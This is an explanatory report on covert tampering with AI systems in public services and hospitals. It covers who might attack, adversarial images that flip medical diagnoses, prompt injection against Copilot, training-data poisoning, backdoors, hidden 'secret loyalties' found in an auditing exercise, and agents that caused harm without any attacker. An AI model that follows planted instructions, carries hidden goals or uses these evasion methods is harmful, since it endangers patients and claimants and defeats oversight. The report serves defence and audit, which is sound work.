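# Silent Manipulation of AI Systems in Government and Health Care: How It Works, How to Detect It and How to Respond

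## How government and health services use AI, and who might tamper with it

Governments and hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks such as reading scans, scoring benefit claims for fraud risk, summarising patient records and answering staff questions about policy. Older software follows rules that a programmer wrote, but most of these systems learned their behaviour from examples, so nobody can read them line by line to check what they will do. That leaves room for a silent compromise, a deliberate and unauthorised change in how a system behaves while it keeps running and its outputs, such as fraud scores, still look normal.

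### Three kinds of system

A classifier or scoring model takes one fixed type of input, such as an image or the fields of a form, and returns a label or a number. A familiar medical use is reading scans. eWeek's *Half of Stroke Patients in England Recover With AI-Powered Care* quotes NHS England's clinical director for stroke as saying every stroke centre in the country now uses software that interprets brain scans in real time, helping doctors choose a treatment sooner.

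Benefit fraud scoring does much the same with form data. In Britain, people who claim Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment. The government made 1.4 million of these advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. According to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record of the tool, the model uses live claim data to estimate the probability of fraud. High-risk requests go to an employee, who approves or declines them without seeing the score or learning that the model picked the case. The department also sends staff a random sample of requests, and the model is about three times as effective at finding fraud as random selection. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* puts the savings since May 2022 at a modest £4.4 million, an estimate, and Civil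 Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports around 7,000 rejected requests over three years.

A large language model learns from a huge body of text and produces text in reply to text. On its own it has no access to a particular patient's notes or last month's rule change, so operators often add retrieval, in which software fetches relevant documents from a store and gives them to the model along with the question. Microsoft 365's Copilot works this way, according to Smith and Ingram's *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025). Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) found that 102 entries in the US government's list of its own AI uses involve versions of Copilot.

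An agent is a language model with software tools attached, so it can act as well as write. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a discharge assistant that works inside a hospital's electronic health record. It drafts the patient's take-home instructions and prepares changes to the medication list. A clinician must approve any change to the list before it is made and any follow-up referral before it goes out. The example is illustrative, but using AI to draft discharge documents is already common. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 34% of US hospitals used AI to write discharge summaries in 2025.

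### The parts of a system, and who controls them

The model is only one component of an AI system. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, defines the AI supply chain as everything needed to build, deploy and operate the system, from data sources to the services that run the model. The discharge assistant shows how the main parts fit together.

The model first learns from training data, which consists of text and past cases. A hospital may then add its own notes in a further round of training, called fine-tuning. Training produces the model weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how the model responds. The weights are stored in files, and anyone who can replace those files can replace the model. The operator then gives the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that it receives before any user writes to it. For this assistant,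 the prompt might include an instruction to list every medicine that changed during the stay. The prompt is plain text, and an authorised person can edit it in a minute.

The document store holds the material the model uses to answer questions. Here, that is the hospital's discharge policies, its drug guidance and the patient's notes, including letters from other clinics. The tools let the assistant open a chart, propose a medication change or prepare a referral, and their permissions limit the damage a manipulated assistant could do. All of this usually runs on computers owned by the supplier or by a cloud company the supplier rents from. The last part of the system is the human reviewer.

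The table compares who controls these parts in a bought system and in one a department runs itself. The middle column is an inference from how suppliers sell such systems, and a particular contract may divide control differently. The right-hand column follows the Department for Work and Pensions' own record.

| Part | Discharge assistant from a supplier | Universal Credit advances model |
|---|---|---|
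| Training data | Model developer, except for any notes the hospital adds | The department, from outcomes of past advances |
| Model weights | Model developer | The department, which also retrains the model |
| System prompt | Supplier, often with sections the hospital can edit | None |
| Document store | Hospital, though outside clinics write some of the contents | None |
| Tools | Supplier builds them; hospital decides which to allow | None; the model only refers cases to staff |
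| Hosting | Supplier or its cloud provider | Department withholds the details |
| Human reviewer | Hospital clinician | Department employee |

Buying an AI system is more common than building one. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that contractors were involved in 72% of the fully deployed US federal uses for which agencies gave any details. Richwine and colleagues found that 85% of hospitals using generative AI (the kind that produces text or images) had tools from third-party developers, and 61% had tools from the company behind their health record system. Only 29% had developed any themselves, and the researchers suspect that "self-developed" mostly means a commercial model with local changes such as new prompts. A hospital that adapts a commercial model this way controls the instructions and the documents, but the weights and training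 data belong to a company it may never have dealt with directly.

Goh and colleagues propose a sensible way to divide the checks. The supplier documents where the training data came from, the hospital's IT security team verifies that account and the model's origin, and a clinical governance committee oversees tests of clinical performance. This works only if the contract requires the supplier to hand over the evidence. Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026), in *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*, argue that standard government procurement covers cost, vendor stability and contractual performance, but not the origins of training data or resistance to attack. Their analysis is conceptual and based on earlier literature, so it identifies a gap that buyers can look for in contracts but doesn't show how common it is.

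Both systems in the table depend on a human reviewer, but human review guards against some mistakes better than others. The Department for Work and Pensions calls it the ultimate safeguard on its fraud model, which is true for honest claimants whom the model wrongly marks as high risk. But the same record mentions requests that the system approves automatically. If someone manages to get a dishonest request a low score, no employee will look at it unless the random sample or another fraud control picks it up.

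### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists protect three properties, which *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies to AI. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, including model weights, training data, prompts and responses. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the weights, the training data or the infrastructure that trains and runs the model. Availability means that the system works when people need it. Confidentiality fails if the discharge assistant reveals one patient's diagnosis to another, and availability fails if the assistant goes down on a Friday afternoon. Integrity fails if someone alters it to leave a blood thinner off certain patients' lists, which the ward may not notice.

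Banerjee and Aarne think integrity gets less attention than availability or confidentiality. Outages immediately cost suppliers money, so market incentives protect availability fairly well, and the research organisation RAND has studied the theft of model weights in detail. Banerjee and Aarne know of no equivalent study of tampering.

Their definition needs to be slightly broader for public services. Someone can craft a scan or a claim form so that the model misjudges it, without altering the model. *Security and Privacy Considerations for Machine Learning Models* (Sehatbakhsh, Daw and colleagues, 2020) still classes this as an attack on integrity, because the aim is to change the outcome. In that wider sense, integrity can fail through altered inputs, hidden instructions or false material in what a language model reads, poisoned training data, and unapproved changes to the installed system.

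Confidentiality still matters here because a leak can be the first step in a manipulation. Sehatbakhsh and colleagues point out that an attacker who has worked out how a model operates can design inputs that fool it. This is presumably why the Department for Work and Pensions withholds its fraud model's name, version, architecture and training data under an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act. As a result, outsiders can check very little beyond the fairness and performance results the department chooses to publish.

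### How much AI is in use

The fullest official count comes from the United States, where federal agencies must list their AI uses every year. The 2025 inventory, published in April 2026, has 3,611 entries. Brookings reports a rise of 69% on the year before and Government Executive a rise of 105%, because they start from different totals for 2024. Some of the growth comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*) that the agency had changed what it reported, with no major change in use.

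Entries in the federal inventory of AI use cases need not be working systems. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts 1,818 as deployed or piloted. The inventory also omits the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. It captures little everyday chatbot use, because the Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) allows agencies to report common off-the-shelf products in consolidated form. FedScoop reports that, according to a senior official at that office, more than three quarters of the large agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

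Agencies classed 445 of the entries as high-impact, meaning that the AI's output is the principal basis for a decision or action with serious effects. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs its own hospitals, accounts for 215 of them, including the summarising of clinical data. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information on safeguards such as testing, monitoring and appeals. An auditor looking for tampering would want to start with those systems, although the missing information does not prove that they are unmonitored.

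Hospitals have adopted AI even faster. Richwine and colleagues analysed a survey of 2,203 non-federal US hospitals, carried out between April and October 2025, and found that 81% used some form of AI, 77% used generative AI and 69% used predictive models. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports a figure of 31.5% for generative AI a year earlier. In the later survey, the most common use was software that listens to a consultation and writes the clinical note, at 73% of hospitals, while 55% used AI to help interpret medical images. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* announces support for a national rollout of the same kind of note-taking tools.

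### Who might tamper, and why

When a model helps decide who gets money, everyone it scores has a reason to influence it. Sehatbakhsh and colleagues analysed this threat in 2020, when by their own account few government services used machine learning. Their attacker is an ordinary user who can submit inputs and see results but has no other access. One of their examples is a dishonest broker in a government loan scheme who queries the risk model repeatedly to learn its thresholds, then exploits them when pricing loans. Health care providers have a similar incentive. In Richwine and colleagues' survey, 45% of hospitals used AI to suggest billing codes from the patient's chart, and a clinic could plausibly word its notes to influence the suggested codes.

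Organised criminals could do this in bulk, but analysts disagree about the threat they pose. Banerjee and Aarne rank states as the most likely attackers, rate insiders and terrorist organisations as moderately likely, and leave criminals off their main list. They argue that tampering with a model takes great skill and pays badly compared with ransomware or data theft. They judge that even poisoning models that hedge funds rely on would not be lucrative enough to justify the effort. But their report covers only frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, and concentrates on attacks through training data. Fooling a benefit model might take far less skill, because attackers can choose what to enter on the form.

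The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) estimates that fraud caused £6.8 billion of British benefit overpayments in 2025–26, and describes payments as exposed to both individuals and organised crime. That much money is a motive for tampering, but the figure doesn't show that anyone has learned to game a model's score. It covers claimants who, with apparent intent, gave false or incomplete information or didn't report a change in their circumstances, and a lie about earnings can fool a human clerk as easily as a model. Advances are also a small part of the problem, with fraud and error there of between nothing and £60 million a year. Still, a group that files false claims in bulk has good reason to notice which ones get through, and the department lets claimants apply again after a refusal.

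Insiders already have access that outsiders would have to gain. Banerjee and Aarne mostly have in mind staff at AI companies, such as someone recruited by a foreign intelligence service, an engineer with a grievance, or an executive with the authority to override controls. Hospitals and agencies also have insiders, who can reach different parts of the system. An administrator who can edit the system prompt or the document store needs no knowledge of machine learning, and could tamper with them simply to move a relative up a waiting list. The threat of prosecution deters some insiders, but presumably fewer when the tampering is unlikely to be noticed.

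States have the largest budgets and the least interest in any single claim. They might want to influence many decisions at once, or to disrupt a service at a moment of their choosing. Banerjee and Aarne cite past operations against nuclear programmes and industrial control systems, and list network intrusion, recruited staff and compromised suppliers as ways to gain access. The supplier route looks the most serious for public services, because so many of them share suppliers. Salahuddin and colleagues write that a breach at a vendor is a breach of every government client on that platform. In Richwine and colleagues' sample, 53% of hospitals used the same health record system, Epic. The risk of exposure deters states, because exposure would harm diplomatic relations and could lead to retaliation.

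Much of the disagreement over criminals therefore arises because analysts have different systems in mind. For the Universal Credit model, a sensible ranking puts applicants and organised fraud first, then staff with access to the retraining data, and states far behind. For a general-purpose model that many agencies rent from one company, Banerjee and Aarne's order looks about right. The discharge assistant falls between the two. Its weights may come from a supplier that a state would think worth attacking, but an outside clinic with no special access can add text to its input by sending a letter.

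## How silent compromise differs from visible failure

A visible failure is an outage, an error message or a plainly wrong output that users soon notice. Hospitals and agencies know how to deal with these failures. Somebody phones the help desk, the supplier fixes the fault and staff work through the backlog. A silent compromise triggers none of these steps, because the people who would normally report a problem have no reason to think there is one.

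In a hypothetical hospital, an AI system rates 400 referrals a day and marks 12% of them (48) as urgent. Staff book the urgent patients first. If the system goes down for an hour, about 17 referrals have to wait (400 divided by 24, assuming they arrive evenly around the clock). Staff know which ones they are and can rate them by hand. If a bad software update makes the system return a blank for every child, the booking clerks will probably notice the same morning.

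Drift is an unintended change in a system's inputs or accuracy over time. For example, family doctors might start using a new letter template, and the ratings slowly get worse. In a silent compromise, someone deliberately makes the system rate certain urgent referrals as routine, and each one then looks like any other routine referral. Typical cases of the four differ as follows.

| | Outage | Plain error | Drift | Silent compromise |
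|---|---|---|---|---|
| What users see | No ratings | Blank or absurd ratings | Normal-looking ratings, less accurate each month | Normal-looking ratings |
| Is the harm selective? | No, it affects everyone at that hour | Sometimes, depending on the fault | Often, but nobody chose who suffers | Often, and the attacker chooses |
| How long it lasts | Minutes to days | Hours to days | Months | Until someone looks in the right place |
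| Do normal tests reveal it? | Yes | Usually | Yes, if the test cases are recent | Only if they reproduce the conditions of the attack |
| What needs repair | The service and the backlog | The fault and the bad outputs | The model, and perhaps recent decisions | The way in, the altered component and every decision since the attack began |

Model drift and silent compromise are the hardest to tell apart because both leave the system running and its ratings plausible. The US Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026) lists drift, data poisoning (planting false examples in training data) and adversarial attacks as separate risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise separates AI agents' unintended failures from those an attacker causes.

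Distinguishing drift from compromise matters because the usual fix for drift, retraining the model on recent data, can make a compromise worse. If someone has poisoned that data, retraining builds the compromise into the new model and may overwrite the evidence.

It can be hard to tell from the outcome alone whether an AI system failed, as a disputed case from Brazil illustrates. According to a June 2026 entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, the family of a 32-year-old woman in Minas Gerais alleged that an AI-assisted system for allocating hospital beds understated the severity of her condition and delayed intensive care. She died hours after her transfer. The state health department denied that the system had failed and said physicians had assessed patients by clinical need and bed availability.

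There is no suggestion of tampering. But her family would have seen only a score that seemed too low, whether it came from a malfunction, a defensible rating or a malicious downgrade. To tell these apart, an investigator needs to know what information the system received and whether an untouched copy of the system would have given the same score.

### Counting the altered decisions

Suppose a manipulation moves 2% of all referrals at the invented hospital from urgent to routine. That is eight a day, so the number marked urgent falls from 48 to 40. If nobody notices for 180 days, the manipulation alters 1,440 decisions out of 72,000. The general formula is

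**altered decisions = daily volume × share altered × days undetected**

and here 400 × 0.02 × 180 = 1,440. It would take about 86 one-hour outages to delay that many referrals, and an outage costs each patient a few hours, whereas a patient in the wrong queue may lose weeks.

The 2% is a share of all referrals, most of which were never urgent. For patients who should have been marked urgent, the chance of a downgrade is one in six.

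Strictly, the last term should run until someone contains the compromise, not just until someone detects it. This whole period is the exposure window. It is also the term that defenders can do most about, because demand sets the volume and the attacker sets the share. If a weekly check caught the manipulation after seven days, the total would be 56. An attacker can respond by altering fewer decisions. At 0.2% of referrals the change would be much harder to notice, but it would take nearly five years to alter 1,440 decisions. (How soon monitoring could pick up the 2% shift is a statistical question for a later section.)

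The formula counts decisions but doesn't measure harm or the work of repair. Some of the 1,440 patients would not be harmed by waiting, and some would be seen anyway because their doctor rang the hospital. Once the hospital learns of the manipulation, it still doesn't know which referrals were altered. Unless its records narrow the search, it has to recheck all 64,800 referrals the system rated routine in those 180 days, or 45 for every one that was altered.

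### Sabotage and subversion

Tests can catch some kinds of manipulation more easily than others. In their report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on a model's integrity into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes the model less capable or more expensive to run, which benchmarks (standard tests with known answers) can detect fairly easily. Subversion plants behaviour that serves the attacker, and testing may not reveal it at all.

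Some subversion is easy to find. Anyone can detect a constant political slant by asking a model enough political questions. A backdoor is harder to find because the planted behaviour appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as a phrase or a type of document, so tests that lack the trigger will miss it. Banerjee and Aarne's greatest long-term worry is what they call secret loyalties, where a model works for the attacker on its own initiative, without a trigger. When they wrote, they thought models were not yet capable of this.

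The referral system could lose the same 1,440 urgent ratings in an obvious way or a hidden one. If the altered model downgrades one urgent referral in six at random, a hospital that runs 100 known urgent cases through it will see about 17 come back as routine, which is hard to miss. Suppose instead that it downgrades only the referrals from a few clinics, which together send a sixth of the urgent cases. If the 100 test cases happen to include none from those clinics, the model gets a perfect score. The harm is just as large, but it all falls on those clinics' patients.

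More testing of the same kind may not help. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, describes an exercise in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. The auditors who had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send it questions failed. One exercise with one planted goal doesn't give a detection rate, but a hospital that rents a commercial model is in the same position as the team that failed.

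The IAPS distinction and the same report's definition of integrity both leave out altered inputs. If someone changes the referral letters or guidance documents that a language model uses, the model will still pass any test that uses clean material.

### How long attackers stay unnoticed

The 180 days in the example are an assumption, and there is little data to check it against. The nearest figure for health care comes from Rahi, Siddika and colleagues (2026). *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* analysed public records of 44 attacker groups, malware families and campaigns that targeted the sector between 2017 and 2024, and reports that campaigns lasted 517 days on average, about 17 months.

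This average rests on five campaigns, which lasted 731, 730, 607, 454 and 61 days. The researchers left out two others recorded as single events with no duration; counting those as zero would lower the mean to 369 days. They call 517 days a lower bound because the data exclude undisclosed intrusions, but those could have been short ones that a hospital stopped early and never publicised, so the true average could be lower.

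A bigger problem is that the figure measures the length of a campaign, and a campaign can have many victims. A group that spent a week inside each of fifty organisations could run for about a year even if every victim noticed quickly. Some of the campaigns also seem to have extended well beyond health care, judging by names such as "Indian Critical Infra." So the data show that some attackers stay active for a year or two, but not how long a typical hospital takes to find them. Rahi and colleagues also cite a US government advisory on Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored operation that kept undetected access to critical infrastructure for more than five years. That figure does measure time unnoticed, but it comes from an extreme case.

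Even perfect data on network intrusions would be only an analogy for the manipulation of AI systems. An intruder has to log in, move between machines and send data out, and security teams have tools to detect these steps. Manipulating an AI system may involve no intrusion at all if the attacker can send a letter or fill in a form. An insider who edits a system prompt once leaves no continuing access for anyone to discover. Both cases suggest longer exposure windows. But manipulation could also be noticed sooner, because it changes what staff and patients see, while a spy who only copies files does not. A manipulated referral system produces eight wrong ratings a day, any of which might strike a doctor as odd.

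Rahi and colleagues similarly argue that a stolen password for ordinary hospital systems leads to a data breach, while one for the platform that manages a diagnostic model could make clinical advice slightly worse without any event that people could observe.

A few durations do come from attacks involving AI. *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, includes a benefit fraud in California that got past automated identity checks for about 14 months. Attackers exploited exposed servers running Ray, software for large AI workloads, for at least seven months before researchers found out. On 13 July 2025, someone inserted destructive instructions into Amazon's Q coding assistant, and Amazon acknowledged the problem ten days later. In the referral example, ten days would mean 80 altered decisions and 14 months about 3,400.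 Six months is therefore a reasonable middle assumption, although three cases that weren't selected systematically can't establish an average.

### Confirmed cases in public services

The July 2026 edition of ATLAS has 68 case studies. MITRE labels 50 of them exercises, mostly demonstrations by researchers, and the other 18 incidents. Only two of the incidents involved someone fooling an AI system that a public body was relying on. Both were frauds that used false faces. Neither was in health care, and neither involved altering the model.

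The first attack was against the Shanghai tax office. Two people bought identity details and face photographs on a black market, used software to turn the photographs into videos with blinking eyes, and played the videos to the office's face recognition check through a modified phone. They then issued invoices through the tax system in the name of a shell company. The scheme began in 2018 and brought in $77 million.

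In the second case, in California, one man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims under stolen identities between October 2020 and December 2021. The state relied on ID.me, whose software compared a selfie with the photo on an identity document, and he wore the same wig in both. He received at least $3.4 million and was later sent to prison. According to *Strengthening Security and Access with Smarter Identity Verification* (2026), a notice from California's Employment Development Department, the agency began adding checks by another supplier, Socure, in August 2025, building on what it had learned during the pandemic.

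These are integrity failures if the term includes altered inputs, and they were silent while they lasted. They also resemble traditional identity fraud, since the wig might well have fooled a human clerk too.

Some of the other 16 incidents carry the label even though nobody tampered with anything. One concerns Clearview AI, which makes a face search tool that police forces use. An outside researcher got into the company's code repository through a misconfigured server and found keys to stored data. MITRE points out that an intruder could have used this access to corrupt the system, but doesn't report that anyone did.

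The closest thing to a textbook silent compromise in the catalogue happened outside government. Someone published a connector that let AI agents send email through a service called Postmark, and waited until it had more than 1,000 downloads a week. An update then added the attacker's address as a hidden recipient of every message. The emails still arrived as usual. (By contrast, the unapproved change to the prompt of the chatbot Grok in 2025, which a later section covers, was obvious to users within hours.)

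Many of the exercises involve products that public bodies use. In 2024, researchers from the security company Zenity sent an email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot give bank details they had chosen when it was asked for a supplier's. Copilot cited the email as its source. In 2025, another team found that an email could make Copilot leak data without anyone opening it. Microsoft fixed that flaw, and there is no evidence that criminals had used it. These demonstrations show that the attacks work on a real product, but not that anyone has carried them out on a hospital or an agency.

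Banerjee and Aarne say that integrity attacks are "already occurring in the wild" and cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator. Pliny planted text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and the text later let users get round the model's safety rules. This is better described as a demonstration on a live system, and it involved no public service. OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026) reports a covert trade in poisoning large models. It is a machine-written summary of news coverage and doesn't tie the trade to any particular government or health system, so it is weak evidence here.

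The AI Incident Database is much larger than ATLAS. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counts 148 new incident numbers between May and July 2026. But the database covers every kind of AI harm. When *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) sorted 133 of its incidents from systems in live use, unreliable outputs and bias were the most common failures. Searching the database for silent compromises would mean reading the entries one by one, and even that would miss any case whose reporter mistook tampering for an ordinary fault.

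### Why the list is so short

Either few people are attacking these systems, or victims rarely find out. The best evidence for the first explanation comes from catalogues of incidents involving AI agents. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) collected 199 incidents, of which 72 caused real-world harm. In 62 of those 72, the agent caused the harm without any attacker. Only two involved prompt injection, in which a language model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. Yet the catalogue also includes 89 attacks demonstrated by researchers, and 76 of those used prompt injection.

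*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) gathered 487 records and found 92 safety failures that involved no adversary. A widely used set of 1,054 security test cases, by comparison, contains only attacks. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) also contrasts the extensive academic literature on attacks with the relatively few incidents documented in operation.

The trend in the first of these catalogues also suggests that criminals are not manipulating agents on a large scale. Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, as agents came into wider use. Incidents with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59, and most of these are demonstrations. If large-scale criminal manipulation were happening, some of the criminals would presumably make mistakes and get caught, and the number caught should be climbing.

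A catalogue of incidents can only contain what somebody noticed. A company will notice if an agent deletes its database, but a poisoned model may show no obvious signs of tampering, as Banerjee and Aarne point out. Banerjee, writing separately, calls this survivorship bias, since nobody hears about the most successful sabotage and victims don't like to publicise it. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) gives yearly totals of 149, 233 and 362 reported AI incidents for 2023 to 2025. It describes these as severe underestimates because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet and the legal thresholds for reporting are high. That is plausible, but those reasons apply to accidents as well as attacks, so they don't show how many of the missing incidents were deliberate.

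The two confirmed public-sector cases give some support to the second explanation. Both were thefts, and stealing money creates payments that investigators can trace. Making a patient wait eleven weeks instead of two leaves no comparable trail, so few health care cases would be confirmed even if manipulation were happening there.

ATLAS describes a case in which someone did look. The logs of a commercial detector for phishing websites contained brand logos that real attackers had altered, apparently by hand, to get past its image models. Phishers encounter such detectors every day, though, and a referral system has far fewer adversaries.

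The reason so few attacks are known probably differs by method. Backdoors in large models are hard to plant and gain attackers little, so it is more likely that few attacks have happened than that many have gone unnoticed. Altering a form or hiding an instruction in a document takes little effort, and few public bodies check for it, so the short list of known cases is weaker evidence that these attacks are rare.

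By the same reasoning, how much a clean record should reassure an operator depends on how likely its checks are to catch a compromise. Suppose a hospital initially puts the chance that someone has tampered with its referral system at 5%. If its checks would catch nine such compromises in ten, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 0.5%. If they would catch only one in ten, finding nothing lowers it only slightly, to about 4.5%.

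## Altered inputs that mislead image readers and scoring models

Evasion means altering an input, such as a scan or a claim form, so that a trained model misjudges it. Researchers showed how to fool spam filters this way as early as 2004, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards agency NIST (2025).

### How small changes add up

The simplest image classifier multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of disease. To lower the total, an attacker slightly darkens every pixel that has a positive weight and slightly brightens every pixel that has a negative one. All the changes then push the same way, and the total moves by

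**shift in score = change per pixel × sum of the absolute weights**

A model might score an image for disease by multiplying each pixel's brightness by a weight and adding the results. If the image has 10,000 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, and the average absolute weight is 0.01, the absolute weights sum to 100. An attacker can then lower the score by 1.0 by changing every pixel by 0.01, up or down depending on the sign of its weight. If the score was 0.5, it falls to −0.5, and the probability of disease, given by the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−score), falls from 62% to 38%. With a cut-off at 50%, the model now classifies a diseased patient as healthy because of a 1% change in brightness that few people would see on a screen.

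Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score, because about half the changes raise it and half lower it. If all the weights are the same size, the typical shift is 0.01, a hundredth of the shift the attacker achieves. A model can therefore work well on grainy scans and still fail against a deliberate change.

This argument comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which extended it to deep networks. A deep network has many layers and no single list of weights for its pixels, but anyone who has the network can calculate its gradient and use that instead. The gradient shows how making each pixel slightly brighter would change the output. The paper's fast gradient sign method calculates the gradient once, then makes every pixel brighter or darker by the same small amount, whichever pushes the output toward an error. Later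 attacks take many smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each.

The pixel arithmetic shows how tiny changes can add up, but it doesn't fully explain why the attack works on deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues thought these networks were vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that networks behave less linearly along the attack direction than along a random one.

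### What the attacker has to know

An attacker needs the model's weights to calculate a gradient. NIST calls an attack that uses them a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and look at the answers. If the answers include a probability, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing an image slightly and seeing whether the probability rises or falls. If the answers are only "disease" or "no disease", the attacker can search for the point where the answer changes. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

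An attacker can also mislead a model without querying it, by training a similar model, altering an image to fool that one and sending the image to the real target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar patterns. It matters to buyers because a supplier may keep its product secret but have built it on a public model that anyone can download.

### Results on medical images

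The most cited early demonstration is by Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*. They built classifiers for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lung and melanoma, each modelled on leading published ones, and attacked all three with and without access to their weights.

In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked seven current models that other software uses to analyse tissue samples. They calculated one noise pattern from a single model and added it unchanged to new images. The calculation took about 13 minutes on one graphics card. The table gives the accuracy each team measured.

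| Task | Clean images | Attacker has the model | Attacker has only a similar model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye disease (2018) | 91% | 0% | 0.01% |
| Collapsed lung (2018) | 95% | 0% | 15% |
| Melanoma (2018) | 88% | 0% | 38% |
| Tissue type (2025) | 96–97% | 12% | 26% and 49% on two other models |

The 2018 tasks had two possible answers, so an accuracy near zero means the attack reversed the diagnosis. The tissue task had nine, so 12% is close to guessing. Wang and colleagues also tried random noise of equal strength, which barely lowered accuracy, as the arithmetic predicts. Their test used small patches of tissue. They expect that a diagnosis from a whole slide would fail too, but they haven't shown it.

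The newest results concern models that answer questions about a scan. Many of these rely on a tokenizer, which converts the image into a sequence of codes. Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, attacked four tokenizers using only their public weights. They measured the damage by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Changing each pixel by at most about one brightness level in 256 reduced the AUC of a classifier that used codes from MedITok, a medical tokenizer, from 0.919 to 0.239.

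A stronger version of the attack, with changes of still only about four levels, worked on LLaVA-Med, a question-answering model that uses MedITok. The model labeled a malignant lesion benign and reported severe eye disease in a healthy retina. Only 1% of its answers stayed correct, even though the attackers never saw the question or the language model. The test was small, with 20 images from each of three collections.

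MedITok was the most accurate of the four on clean images but the most fragile under this attack, so buyers can't take specialist medical training as evidence of resistance. The damage also depended on how the rest of the system used the codes. A different attack ruined classifiers that worked from a reconstructed image but mostly spared those that used the codes directly. A supplier's robustness figure therefore applies only to the configuration the supplier tested.

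Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* that a success rate also doesn't measure how visible the changes are or whether they work on other models. In *When Background Matters* (2026), an attack on medical image-and-text models succeeded more often as the changes became easier to see.

### Getting at the image

Finlayson, Wang, Loughzali and their colleagues all assumed that anyone using their faint-noise attacks could already alter the digital image. The best evidence that someone could do this inside a hospital is still a covert security test reported in *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019). The researchers connected a device to a CT scanner in a working hospital, then intercepted and altered its scans.

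In one study, researchers used AI to add realistic lung tumours to scans or remove real ones. Three radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with added tumours and passed 94% of those with tumours removed as healthy. Even after a warning, their error rates were 60% for added tumours and 87% for removed ones. A lung cancer screening model got every altered scan wrong.

An intruder who can reach the archive might well prefer this method. Faint noise misleads only the software, and a radiologist who opens the scan can still see the tumour. Such noise is most dangerous where staff check the scans that the software marks as normal last, or not at all.

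Remote access to some medical imaging services looks possible. In *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet for services that use DICOM, the standard for exchanging medical images. After removing decoys, they found 3,979 that had no encryption and didn't check who was connecting. DICOM includes a command for storing files, so an attacker could plant false images on any server that lets anyone use that command. For ethical reasons, the team didn't test this, and the count doesn't show how many of these services feed an AI system.

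In *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) examined 15 AI devices authorised in the United States and judged that 11 could be fed false data through connected equipment. One was a mammogram reader, which an attacker could reach through the hospital's image server. The researchers analysed known vulnerabilities and did not attack installed devices.

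People who submit images as part of their job can mislead the software that reads them without breaking into it. Finlayson and colleagues imagine an insurer that pays for skin surgery only if its software confirms the diagnosis, and a dermatologist who adds noise to borderline photographs so that it does. Sending another patient's photograph would be riskier, because software could compare it with earlier images of the patient being treated. Noise leaves the patient recognisable, and experts often disagree about borderline cases anyway. The dermatologist would need only the ability to submit images, which is the least demanding kind of access.

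### Gaming a fraud score

Benefit claimants, like the dermatologist, supply the input themselves. A fraud model may have dozens of inputs where an image has thousands, so tiny changes don't add up to much. But the changes can be larger, because nobody reviewing a claim has an original version to compare it with.

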